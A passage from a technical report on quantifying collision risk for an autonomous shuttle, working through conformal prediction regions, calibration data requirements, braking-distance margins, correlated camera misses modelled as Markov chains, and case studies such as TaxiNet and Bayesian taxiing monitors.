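If the pedestrian is within the radius of the predicted position, the vehicle's actual distance from them is at least the safety margin. The planner uses model predictive control, which means it computes a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, applies the first, then observes the pedestrians again and replans.

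The radius must be large enough at every time step. Lindemann and colleagues use the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the total failure probability over *T* steps to at most *a*, they allow each step a failure probability of *a*/*T*, which makes every circle larger.

The first test had three simulated pedestrians and a target of 95% coverage over 20 steps. All the circles contained the pedestrians in 498 of 500 test paths (99.6%). The second test put a car and four pedestrians at an intersection in CARLA, again with a target of 95%. Of the 2,600 sets of paths recorded, 1,500 were used for calibration. The car came too close to a pedestrian in 1 of 100 runs.

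That result is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't quite apply to it. Each run had 60 planning steps, but calibration data were scarce, so the circles divide the 5% among only 30. The union bound therefore allows a 10% failure probability over a whole run. For each prediction length, Lindemann and colleagues also used the smallest radius across different starting times, which weakens the guarantee further. The test result alone is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 4.7%.

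In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) give each path a single score, its largest error at any step. One radius calculation then covers the whole path, so they don't have to divide the allowed failure probability a among the time steps. Because errors usually grow with time, a plain maximum would make the early circles needlessly large, so they multiply each step's error by a weight. They choose the weights on one part of the calibration data and calculate the radius on another, because using the same data for both would break the guarantee. They report much smaller regions than with the union bound, both for pedestrians and for the altitude of a simulated F-16.

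### How many encounters the shuttle needs

The rank (n + 1)(1 − a) can't exceed n, or there is no score at that rank and the radius is infinite. The smallest usable calibration set therefore has

**n = 1/a − 1**

encounters. For the shuttle's limit on wrong predictions, a = 5 × 10⁻⁶, this is 199,999. They must be encounters in which somebody ends up in the path, because the limit applies to those. People who wait quietly at the kerb would only dilute the set. Such an encounter occurs at 1 crossing in 100.

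| Guarantee | Encounters | Crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% coverage | 9 | 900 |
| 99.9% coverage | 999 | 99,900 |
| The shuttle's limit | 199,999 | 20 million |
| The shuttle's limit, with 95% confidence in this particular radius | about 600,000 | 60 million |
| The shuttle's limit, divided among ten time steps | 1,999,999 | 200 million |
| The shuttle's limit, in fog alone | 199,999 in fog | 2 billion |

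One shuttle making 100,000 crossings a year would need 200 years to record the minimum set, and 50 such shuttles would need four. Even with that set, the resulting radius would have a 37% chance of falling short of its target coverage. If the developer retrains the predictor, the software can recalculate the errors from the old recordings, provided that none of them were used in the training.

With the minimum set, the radius is also the largest error in 199,999 encounters. One person sprinting across the road could determine the radius, and the shuttle might then be unable to pass anyone standing near the kerb. Lindemann and colleagues mention this "robot freezing problem", in which uncertainty becomes so large that the robot has no acceptable way forward.

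The developer could reduce these numbers by showing that most failures of the circle are harmless, such as when a person leaves it by walking away from the shuttle. If at most 1 failure in 100 led to a collision, a could be 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the minimum set would have 1,999 encounters. But the developer would need separate evidence for the 1 in 100, and it would have to come from the rare encounters where the prediction was badly wrong.

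### When conditions change

A calibration set from dry summer days may be useless on the first icy morning. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, address this with robust conformal prediction, which adds a correction to the radius:

**robust radius = ordinary radius + correction for a shift of size r**

The correction protects against every distribution of errors within a distance r of the calibration distribution. A large r leads to very cautious plans, so the first step is to try to reduce the mismatch by training a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for a measurable condition, such as traffic density. During a drive, the vehicle measures the condition, generates artificial errors for it and calculates r from them.

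They tested this in a simulated corridor with two oncoming or passing agents and ten different shifts in how the agents moved. The generative model had been trained on five of the shifts. When the vehicle planned only once, fixed calibration data and uncorrected artificial data both led to frequent safety violations. The two versions with the correction kept their coverage at the 90% target in all ten environments, with almost no safety violations. Replanning prevented many collisions for the weaker methods, even where their coverage was poor.

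The weak point is r, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge nobody can know without prior information. They estimate it from a few recordings of the new conditions or from similar conditions. A rough estimate may do for a target of 90%, but the shuttle's limit is much harder to guarantee. Suppose the developer measures the shift by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If that difference might be 0.001, the failure probability could rise by 0.001, which is 200 times the limit, so no finite radius could guarantee the limit against every such shift.

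Generating the data also takes time. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, but with 500 to 1,000 artificial samples the total was nearly half a second. At 5 metres per second, the shuttle travels almost 2.5 metres in that time.

### Pedestrians who react

Lindemann and colleagues assume the car doesn't affect how pedestrians move, which they consider roughly true if the car drives cautiously. But people at a kerb watch an approaching vehicle before they step out. If the developer makes the shuttle brake later, people will react differently and the recorded errors will no longer apply. New recordings give a new radius, which changes the shuttle's driving again.

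Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by changing the driving in stages. After each stage, they calculate a radius q from the latest recordings and enlarge it by the most that the next change in driving could alter a pedestrian's path. The size of that change depends on the new radius, so they use a number κ that combines how strongly the plan responds to the radius and how strongly pedestrians respond to the plan. If q is smaller than the current radius r, the next one is

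**new radius = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)**

For example, if r is 2 metres, q is 1 metre and κ is 0.25, the radius falls to 1.2 metres, which is still above q.

In a test with a simulated car and pedestrian, a 90% coverage target and 1,000 recordings per stage, the method kept coverage at the target as the radius settled at about 0.78. With calibration from the first stage only, or from pedestrians who did not react to a car, the radius was about 0.54 and coverage fell almost to zero. Coverage fell so far partly because the predictor deliberately ignored the pedestrian's reaction and there was little random variation, so nearly every path missed the prediction by a similar amount. The simulated pedestrian also moved away from the car, so leaving the predicted region didn't necessarily mean danger. In a second test, with quadcopters, every method avoided all collisions because the other aircraft had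 learned to keep clear.

To use this method, the shuttle's developer would need a reliable limit on how strongly any pedestrian reacts to a change in driving. Such a limit seems hard to obtain, since a startled child may jump forward or back. The published formula for 95% confidence is also impractical for rare failures. It requires calibration at the stricter level a − √(ln 20 / 2n), which is positive for the shuttle only if the number of encounters, n, exceeds about 60 billion. Using the Beta distribution gives the same confidence with 600,000 encounters.

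Huang and colleagues instead simulate how people would react to the robot's current plan, recalculate the radii from the simulation and replan. With ten people around the robot, coverage was 93%, compared with 85% for radii calculated beforehand from people without a robot present. Both exceed the guaranteed 75%. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 runs with the new method and 99 with the old one, so the better coverage had no visible effect on safety. The same software controlled the people in both the planner's simulation and the test, and real pedestrians would not behave as it does. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) uses a similar iterative approach and reports success rates up to 9.6% better than other conformal methods, again in simulation and with only two or three agents.

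The union bound can also make a guarantee empty. Huang and colleagues prove that the robot avoids all N people over T time steps with probability at least 1 − aNT. In their test, a was 0.05, N was 10 and T was 5, so the lower bound is −1.5, which any probability exceeds.

### The vehicle's own motion

These guarantees assume that the planner has an exact model of its own vehicle. Lindemann and colleagues found that this failed even in a simulator. Their "bicycle model", which merges each pair of wheels into one, did not match the car in CARLA. They had to let the planner relax its distance condition so that it could always find a plan. On a real road, load and grip also vary, so the model needs an error term w:

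**next state = model(current state, command) + w**

The simplest approach sets limits on w and calculates the reachable set, which contains every state that the vehicle could get into within those limits. For braking, the calculation is short:

**stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)**

| Case | Speed (m/s) | Delay (s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
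| Shortest | 4.8 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Expected | 5.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Longest | 5.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 9.4 |

If all three ranges hold, the shuttle stops in 5.3 to 9.4 metres, so a planner that always allows 9.4 metres never stops it too late. The braking budget of 5 × 10⁻⁶ then has to cover only the chance that a value falls outside its range, for example because fallen leaves reduce the deceleration below 2.0.

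A reachable set can also replace the prediction of the pedestrian's motion. The shuttle needs 2.4 seconds to stop from 5 metres per second in the expected case. Someone who moves at up to 3 metres per second could cover 7.2 metres in that time, so the shuttle would have to brake for anyone within 7.2 metres of its path. If the shuttle is travelling at 2 metres per second, it stops in 1.2 seconds and the distance falls to 3.6 metres. Slowing down near people may therefore be easier to justify than collecting 199,999 encounters, although some people run faster than 3 metres per second and these distances would not cover them.

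Fixed limits can be wider than necessary in some conditions, because the model may be accurate on a dry road and poor on a wet one. A Gaussian process can learn the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted motion, and give its mean and standard deviation in each condition. The standard deviation is small near the recorded data and grows further away from them. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, a function that sets how similar the residuals should be in two similar conditions. A badly chosen kernel can make the standard deviation too small on a surface where there are no data.

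The planner can use the standard deviation in a chance constraint:

**P(stopping distance ≤ available distance) ≥ 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁶**

Suppose the stopping distance has a mean of 7.0 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If it follows a normal distribution, the margin must be 4.42 standard deviations, or 2.2 metres, so the shuttle has to start braking 9.2 metres away.

That result depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom has the same general shape but more extreme values, and with the same mean and standard deviation it gives a failure probability of about 0.0012, more than 200 times the limit. If the developer knows only the mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality requires a margin of 447 standard deviations, or 224 metres. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots in crowds, similarly relies on conformal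 prediction because uncertainty regions from an assumed model can fail when the model is wrong or conditions change.

Conformal prediction would also work for braking, with the extra stopping distance as the score. Emergency stops can be performed on a test track without pedestrians, but collecting 199,999 of them at one a minute, day and night, would take 139 days. Gentle stops from ordinary service could not be used instead, because they aren't exchangeable with emergency stops.

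A small error in the braking model can push the failure probability over its limit. Suppose a full shuttle needs half a metre more to stop and the model ignores this. The 2.2-metre margin shrinks to 1.7 metres, or 3.42 standard deviations, and the failure probability rises to about 0.0003. If the shuttle is full in 1 encounter in 10, the average failure probability per encounter is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, seven times the braking limit. Per crossing this is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, more than the whole vehicle's target of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

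### Adding the two errors

Prediction and braking may fail together. Rain, for instance, makes people run and lengthens the stopping distance. The developer therefore can't safely assume independence, but the union bound doesn't need it:

**P(prediction or braking fails) ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 1 × 10⁻⁵**

This sum is at most twice the true probability, which would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ if the two failures always happened together. If they were independent, the sum would be too high by only 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A sum over 30 time steps can be up to 30 times too high, because one mistaken prediction can cause failures at every step. The single score that Cleaveland and colleagues use avoids this overestimate, which makes it worth the extra work.

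The difference is larger when measured in metres. Suppose the errors in the pedestrian's position along the road and in the stopping distance are both normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Separate margins of 2.2 metres for each error add up to 4.4 metres. If the errors were independent, a single margin of 3.0 metres would keep the total failure probability at 1 × 10⁻⁵. The extra 1.4 metres remove the need to prove independence, but they also make the shuttle brake earlier for people who were never in danger.

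The same rule applies to confidence. If the developer has 95% confidence in each of the two bounds, the confidence that both are correct may be as low as 90%.

### The disputed link to safety

Papers on uncertainty estimation often cite safety as their purpose, but Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that these papers rarely explain the connection. A safety requirement for a component might concern a fault such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car or misestimating a direction by more than 10 degrees. The fault is either present or absent, so a safety engineer can't interpret an uncertainty of 0.3 until somebody shows how it relates to the fault. There is also no correct value to check the 0.3 against.

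They propose using the uncertainty estimate only as an alarm. The developer lists the faults, sets a threshold and measures on test data what share of the faults the alarm detects. ISO 26262 already uses this measure, called diagnostic coverage, for hardware. The proposal avoids having to interpret the uncertainty value and gives a number that can be used in a fault tree. If the predictor were badly wrong in 1 encounter in 1,000, an alarm that caught 99% of these cases in time would leave a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, still twice the limit for wrong predictions. Diagnostic coverage must be reported with a false-alarm rate, however, because an alarm that always sounds would detect every fault but prevent the shuttle from operating.

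Sicking and colleagues propose a procedure for connecting the two fields. Developers turn the application's needs into measurable acceptance criteria, choose an estimation method that suits them, then test it and look for systematic weaknesses. In one example, a factory model passes doubtful products to a human inspector so that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave with a defect. This requirement is easy to test by counting defective products. In another, a medical system should give no answer unless it is 99.5% certain, a requirement that still depends on what the 99.5% means.

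Conformal planning answers this more directly, because the planner uses the radius in its distance condition and the allowed failure probability, a, limits how often the radius is too small. But the planning experiments with stated targets allowed failure probabilities of 5% or 10%, at least 10,000 times the shuttle's limit for wrong predictions.

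## How detection errors become collisions

A planner can only keep its distance from people the camera has detected. Under the budget, the probability of missing a pedestrian who is in the path can be at most 1 × 10⁻⁵, but detector tests measure errors per image.

Multiplying detection error rates is not enough to calculate the probability of a collision. Missing someone 50 metres away makes no difference if the shuttle detects them at 30 metres, so an error matters only in some states. An error also changes the next state, because a shuttle that misses a pedestrian keeps its speed and has less room to stop when the next image arrives. Misses also tend to occur in successive images, because the fog and the pedestrian's dark coat are still there a tenth of a second later.

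### Five frames in fog

Suppose the shuttle's camera takes ten frames a second and, in fog, a pedestrian first becomes visible at 9.4 metres. At 5 metres per second, the shuttle moves half a metre between frames and needs 7.0 metres to stop. It therefore gets five useful frames, the last at 7.4 metres. Detecting the pedestrian in any one of them lets the shuttle stop in time, so a sustained miss means missing the pedestrian in all five.

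The camera misses the pedestrian in 20% of foggy frames. If the frames were independent, the probability of five misses would be

**0.2⁵ = 0.00032**

Now suppose that a miss is followed by another miss with probability 0.84. The first miss still has probability 0.2, but the other four are much more likely:

**0.2 × 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.1**

This is about 300 times higher, although the camera misses 20% of frames in both cases. After a detection, the next frame is a miss with probability 0.04, which keeps the average at 20%. The figure for fog in the shuttle's table is also 0.1. Since fog is present at 1 crossing in 100, the independent calculation would add 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ to the average miss probability, about a third of the limit, while the correlated one adds 0.001, or 100 times the limit.

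Even with the 0.84, the overall miss rate does not determine the probability of five misses in a row. Suppose the camera never detects one in six pedestrians in fog, and misses each of the others in 4% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The overall miss rate is again 20%, and a miss is again followed by another with probability 0.84, but the probability of five misses in a row is now about 0.17.

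The difference grows if the shuttle slows down to get more frames. At 4 metres per second, it needs only 4.8 metres to stop and moves 0.4 metres between frames, so it gets 12 useful frames instead of five.

| How misses in fog depend on each other | All 5 frames missed (5 m/s) | All 12 frames missed (4 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00032 | 0.000000004 |
| Each miss followed by another with probability 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
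| One pedestrian in six never seen | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Upper bound for any dependence | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last row holds because missing every frame requires missing the first. The second and third rows would lead to different decisions, because slowing down helps a good deal in the second but not at all in the third. To tell them apart, the developer has to look at long runs of misses. After ten misses in a row, the chance of an eleventh is 0.84 in the second row but almost 1 in the third.

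### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

The five-frame calculation is a small Markov chain, a model that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Its states are the number of frames missed so far, plus "detected" and "too late to stop". Working backwards from the last frame gives the probability of ending in "too late to stop". It is 0.84 after four misses, 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71 after three, 0.59 after two and 0.50 after one. Before the first frame, it is 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.1.

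Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm do this for much larger chains. For each state s, they solve

**p(s) = Σ P(s → s′) p(s′)**

where p is 1 for a collision and 0 for a state from which no collision is possible. The analyst writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the car never enters the crossing while a pedestrian is there", and the software calculates the probability that the chain meets it.

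The transition probabilities can come from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give a short algorithm. For every state of the car and every answer that the classifier could give, they look up what the controller would do and which state would follow. They then add the probability of that answer to the transition:

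**P(s → s′) = Σ P(answer | true class), over all answers that take the car from s to s′**

In one example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells. It must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is beside cell 57, but must not stop if another object or nothing is there. The car can change its speed by only one cell per step. In one confusion matrix, the classifier recognises a pedestrian with probability 10/15, labels them as an object with probability 2/15 and detects nothing with probability 3/15.

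If the car starts at ten cells per step, it has to slow down at every step to stop in time. It also slows down for an object, so for the first nine steps it does no harm to mistake the pedestrian for one. In the last step the same mistake is fatal, because the controller lets the car roll past an object at one cell per step. The probability of stopping is therefore

**(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895**

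The car stops for the pedestrian with probability 0.0895, or about one time in eleven. The paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 0.895.

A slower car was generally more likely to meet the requirement because it had more chances to recover from a detection error. Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between recall (the share of pedestrians found) and precision (the share of reported pedestrians who are real). Higher recall made the car stop more reliably for pedestrians, but also more often for objects and empty pavements. They conclude that maximising either measure alone can't satisfy all the requirements.

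The algorithm treats every step as a new draw from the same matrix. This is the independence assumption from the top row of the shuttle's table, and it is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the algorithm. A developer can relax it by including the previous result in the state and using separate matrices for frames after a miss and frames after a detection, as in the 0.84 example. Estimating these matrices requires test data in their original order, which an ordinary confusion matrix does not preserve.

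### Detection measured by distance

A single matrix for all distances is also misleading, and common detector scores have the same fault. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that neither mean average precision nor the score used with nuScenes, a public driving dataset, accounts for an object's distance. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) adds that standard scores treat many kinds of error alike, even though a bounding box that stops short of an obstacle's near side, for example, is more dangerous than one that stops short of its far side. The paper proposes its own score and compares it with the collision rate in simulated driving.

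In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) use a separate confusion matrix for each 10-metre band of distance, up to 100 metres. They also propose a matrix that counts situations instead of objects. If five people are waiting at a crossing, the car has to stop whether the detector finds one or all five, so the matrix records only whether the detector found any pedestrian.

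One study tested the object detector YOLOv3 on the first 85 nuScenes scenes, using two labelled frames a second from the front camera. Within 10 metres, YOLOv3 found 31 of 152 pedestrians, or 20%. Counted by frame, it recognised that a pedestrian was present in 27 of 101. The study then modelled a car approaching a crosswalk as a Markov chain and analysed it with the model checker Storm. Even with a maximum speed of one cell per step, the car met its requirements only about 20% of the time.

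The detector was trained on a different dataset and used a single camera, so these results are weak evidence about a modern vehicle. The comparison between the matrices is more useful. At low speeds, splitting the ordinary matrix by distance roughly doubled the calculated probability of meeting the requirements, with the same detector and images. An analysis that ignores distance can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

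Badithela and colleagues regard the lack of tracking as another source of pessimism, since tracking software can keep following a pedestrian through a few missed frames. But tracking helps only after the detector has found the pedestrian. If it never does, treating the frames as independent makes the result too optimistic. It is hard to say which effect is larger without knowing how misses are correlated across frames.

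The matrices also leave out detections that match no labelled object. As a result, the matrix for objects within 10 metres counts all 2,722 empty cases as correct, and the modelled car never brakes for a nonexistent object at that range. For the shuttle, this omission would probably not hide a collision with the pedestrian ahead, but it could hide sudden stops that injure standing passengers.

### TaxiNet

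Boeing's experimental TaxiNet shows more clearly how errors change the next state. TaxiNet is a neural network that uses a camera image of a taxiway to estimate the aircraft's offset from the centreline and the angle of its heading relative to the centreline. A controller steers using these two estimates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and the network with confusion matrices from 11,108 images. It divides the offset into five classes and the heading into three. The network puts 62% of images in the right offset class and 70% in the right heading class.

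The matrix for heading shows that the errors depend on the state:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The chain repeats three steps: the network estimates the aircraft's position, the controller chooses to go straight or turn, and the aircraft moves. The chain has two failure states, one where the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centreline and has left the taxiway, and one where it has turned by more than 35 degrees.

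Păsăreanu and colleagues print the whole model but show the resulting failure probabilities only in plots. The first few moves can be worked out by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead goes straight with probability 0.61. Because of wrong readings, it turns left with probability 0.12 and right with probability 0.27. After a right turn, the network reads the heading correctly only about half the time. From there, the aircraft turns right again with probability 0.037, which is a failure. The probability of turning too far in the first two moves is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.

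The overall accuracy of 70% is not enough to calculate this figure, because the figure depends on which mistakes the network makes, where the aircraft goes as a result, and how accurate the network is on images from there. Mistakes can also cancel out. If the network estimates that a centred aircraft is too far right and heading left, the controller goes straight, which is the correct action.

The study also tests a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The guard uses rules about the activity of individual neurons, which software extracted from a separate set of 5,554 images. It rejects 18% of the images, and accuracy on the rest rises to 66% for offset and 76% for heading. The same hand calculation, extended to three moves, shows the effect:

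| Probability of failure within three moves | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard roughly halves both probabilities, though accuracy improves by only a few percentage points. But the model favors the guard by assuming that the aircraft doesn't move while the system takes another image after a rejection. The system gives up after ten rejections in a row, which Păsăreanu and colleagues report as very unlikely. If the images are independent, the probability of this at any one step is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If a rejection were followed by another with probability 0.9, for example because of a dirty lens, the probability would be about 7%. Giving up is the safe response, so repeated rejections would make the aircraft much less useful but not more dangerous.

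The chain also treats the offset error and the heading error as independent, although both come from the same image. The study acknowledges that a joint matrix would be more precise. It also assumes that the images represent each state fairly and that conditions do not change over time.

### Confidence in the aircraft's position

Conditions did change in an earlier study of a similar taxiing system. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) estimated during the taxi run how likely the aircraft was to be within 2 metres of the runway's centreline. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same Bayesian network for each moment and adds arrows from one moment to the next. In this model, the aircraft's true position depends on its previous true position, the neural network's last estimates and the current image.

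The model divides the aircraft's true position into nine ranges, its estimated offset into six, and its estimated heading into three. Another variable indicates whether the image looks unlike the training data. Asaadi and colleagues learned the probabilities from a flight simulator. The model predicts two seconds ahead in six equal steps, because the aircraft would take about two seconds to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

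In one test scenario, the model gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within 2 metres. The claim counts as failed when the probability of being further away reaches 30%. The researchers chose this threshold with their industrial partners to balance the danger of leaving the runway against the problem of stopping too often. The system commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop, depending on the probability.

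They compared both the model's verdicts and the neural network's estimate alone with the simulator's true positions. "Noticed" is the share of cases beyond 2 metres that each method recognised, and "false alarms" is the share of acceptable positions that the method rejected.

| Test conditions | Neural network alone: noticed | False alarms | Bayesian model: noticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
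| Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2% |

The first three rows are for a neural network trained on afternoon images, and the last two are for one trained only in clear weather. Under an overcast midday sky, the second network missed 99% of the excursions. An aircraft taxiing under that sky would have it for the whole run, so the network would be wrong almost every time. A Markov chain with one average matrix would instead spread these errors over all conditions, as if the weather were drawn anew for each frame.

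The Bayesian model did much better, but some of the improvement may come from classifying each image a second time rather than from following the position over time. It contains its own image classifier, made of 280 decision trees, and Asaadi and colleagues built the model from about 37,000 images with known positions. They are only "cautiously optimistic" about the comparison, and say that getting enough useful data was a challenge.

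The 95% is also hard to use in a failure budget because it applies to one moment, while a two-minute taxi run contains about 360 steps of a third of a second. If the aircraft had a 5% chance of being too far out at each step, the chance of at least one excursion during the run could be anywhere from 5% to almost 100%, depending on how correlated the steps are. Stronger correlation helps here because it means fewer separate excursions. It did harm for the shuttle in fog, where only many misses in a row were dangerous. Whether independence is a cautious assumption therefore depends on what counts as failure.

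### From position errors to decisions

A detector may also find the pedestrian but report the wrong position. *Dependable Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Perception Uncertainties* (Zhang, 2024), a University of Waterloo thesis, examines how this error affects the vehicle's decisions, using the university's WATonoBus shuttle as a case study. It first uses a hazard analysis to identify which perception errors could cause harm at the vehicle level, then focuses on errors in a pedestrian's position.

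To describe those errors, Zhang uses polynomial chaos expansion. The method writes an uncertain quantity Y as a weighted sum of polynomials in a random variable z with a known distribution:

**Y ≈ c₀ + c₁ψ₁(z) + c₂ψ₂(z) + …**

The polynomials ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, so the mean of Y is c₀ and its variance is c₁² + c₂² + …. Suppose the shuttle's error in the pedestrian's position has c₀ = 0.3, c₁ = 0.4 and c₂ = 0.1, in metres. The mean error is 0.3 metres and the standard deviation is √0.17, or about 0.41 metres. Once the developer has fitted the coefficients, they can calculate both figures without further sampling.

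Zhang divides the area around the vehicle into zones, each with its own expansion, and tests the method in simulation and on recordings made in sun and snow. A dynamic Bayesian network then calculates how the estimated errors affect the rest of the system. An influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with added nodes for choices and their value, uses the result to select an action. The vehicle can stop, go, lower its maximum speed or keep a larger buffer around obstacles.

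Whether the shuttle should stop depends on how likely a collision is and how much worse it would be than an unnecessary stop. If hitting someone counts as 10,000 times worse, the shuttle should stop whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. A larger margin of error on the pedestrian's position can raise the probability above this threshold even if the most likely position has not changed. Zhang reports better safety in simulations with unexpected pedestrian behaviour and on real recordings with changing weather.

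This helps make better decisions but bounds the risk only indirectly. The weight given to a collision relative to other outcomes is a judgement, and a wrong judgement changes when the shuttle stops. As with stopping distances, the variance gives little information about extreme errors. If the detector draws no box, there is no position error to put into the expansion, so the sustained misses need a separate calculation.

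Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* that an uncertainty measure has meaning only through how the rest of the system uses it. For example, the shuttle's detector might report an uncertainty of 0.3 whenever fog hides part of the view. With the same detector and the same errors, this report makes the shuttle safer if the planner slows down when uncertainty reaches 0.25, but has no effect if the threshold is 0.5.

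Their first analysis begins with a requirement on the whole system:

**P(cost of the action > c) < α**

They then measure how the planner and controller respond to different combinations of error and reported uncertainty. They use the results to derive the conditions that the uncertainty measure must satisfy for the whole system to meet the requirement. Like CUBICS, the derivation uses contracts of assumptions and guarantees.

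The second analysis measures robustness. Deglurkar and colleagues disturb the system's input by different amounts and find all the disturbances for which the average cost stays below a limit. The larger this set is, the more robust the system. A developer can use this analysis to compare a planner that accounts for uncertainty with one that ignores it.

They apply both analyses to a driving system, using real recordings from Boston and Singapore, and to a system that detects obstructions on runways. In the driving system, the uncertainty comes from a network that forecasts how other road users will move. The same forecast provides two different measures of that uncertainty.

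The idea fits well with Aravantinos and Schlicht's earlier proposal to judge uncertainty by the faults it detects, and also covers what happens after the alarm. But the analysis treats each pass through the system as a single decision. The inputs and outputs may include a history of observations or a sequence of actions, but the framework doesn't model how a wrong action affects the next image. An average cost can also stay low when a very few encounters end badly. For the shuttle, the developer would still need a chain that connects the frames.

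### More states, fewer data

The number of states in such a chain grows quickly as variables are added. Suppose the developer divides the shuttle's distance into 100 steps and its speed into 20, and gives the pedestrian 20 possible positions and 5 walking speeds. With three kinds of weather and between zero and five frames missed by the camera, the chain has 3.6 million states. A second pedestrian, with their own position, speed and count of missed frames, multiplies this by 600, to about 2 billion. Badithela and colleagues note that model checkers have handled chains with billions of states, but a third pedestrian would bring the total to more than a trillion.

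Calculating a confidence interval for the failure probability is harder than calculating the probability itself. For TaxiNet, PRISM calculated the probability in less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of N = 30. For the intervals, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, which turns the failure probability into a formula with the transition probabilities as unknowns, then looks for the highest and lowest values that fit the test data. FACT could not get beyond N = 4, or three moves, within two hours. For probabilities around one in a million, which is not far from the shuttle's limits, the intervals didn't even widen consistently as the confidence level rose, perhaps because the optimisation software could not handle such small numbers.

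To get as far as N = 4, they had to leave out every transition that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left was read as heading right, so this error has a probability of zero in the model, but the data are compatible with a probability of up to about 0.14% at 95% confidence. If the aircraft is already heading left and slightly off-centre, this error usually makes it turn further left, which is a failure. Including the error at 0.14% raises the probability of failure from that state about twentyfold, from 0.00004 to 0.0009. The total probability of failure over a few moves hardly changes, because failures to the right are much more common. The omitted transitions made very little difference in the one case that they could compare, but with a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵, these transitions could matter a great deal.

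One response is to give each transition an interval instead of a single probability and have the model checker find the worst combination of values. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) cites work on these imprecise Markov chains, along with a method that uses conformal prediction to bound perception errors separately for different states. For the shuttle, suppose the developer recorded 200 misses in fog, and another miss followed 168 of them. The 95% interval for the probability of a repeated miss, 0.84, runs from about 0.79 to 0.89, which puts the probability of a sustained miss between 0.08 and 0.13. That range accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the structure of the chain, so it excludes the 0.17 found for pedestrians whom the camera never sees.

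A conservative model can cover them too, if its bound holds whatever happened in earlier frames. Suppose the developer could show that the camera's chance of missing the pedestrian is at most 0.1 in every frame, even after any number of previous misses. Five misses in a row would then have a probability of at most 0.1⁵, which equals the limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵. The fifth frame is the hardest, because only about 1 encounter in 10,000 would begin with four misses, and those encounters would include most of the people whom the camera can't see at all. To show with 95% confidence that the fifth frame meets the bound, the developer needs at least 29 such encounters, all of them ending in a detection. Collecting 29 would take about 290,000 encounters with pedestrians, almost as many as the 300,000 needed to test for sustained misses directly. This approach therefore saves test data only if the developer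 assumes that the camera does as well after four misses as it did before the first.

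## Redundant sensors and common causes

So far the calculations have used only the shuttle's camera, but it also has a lidar. Suppose each sensor has its own detection software, and the shuttle brakes if either of them reports a person in its path. It then fails to brake only if both channels miss the same person. If the two channels fail independently, their probabilities multiply:

**P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses)**

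Each channel misses 0.00118 of pedestrians on average, so the product is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, well inside the limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Two sensors that are each 118 times too unreliable would together be good enough. (The braking rule matters here. If the shuttle braked only when both channels agreed, it would miss nearly twice as many people as with the camera alone.)

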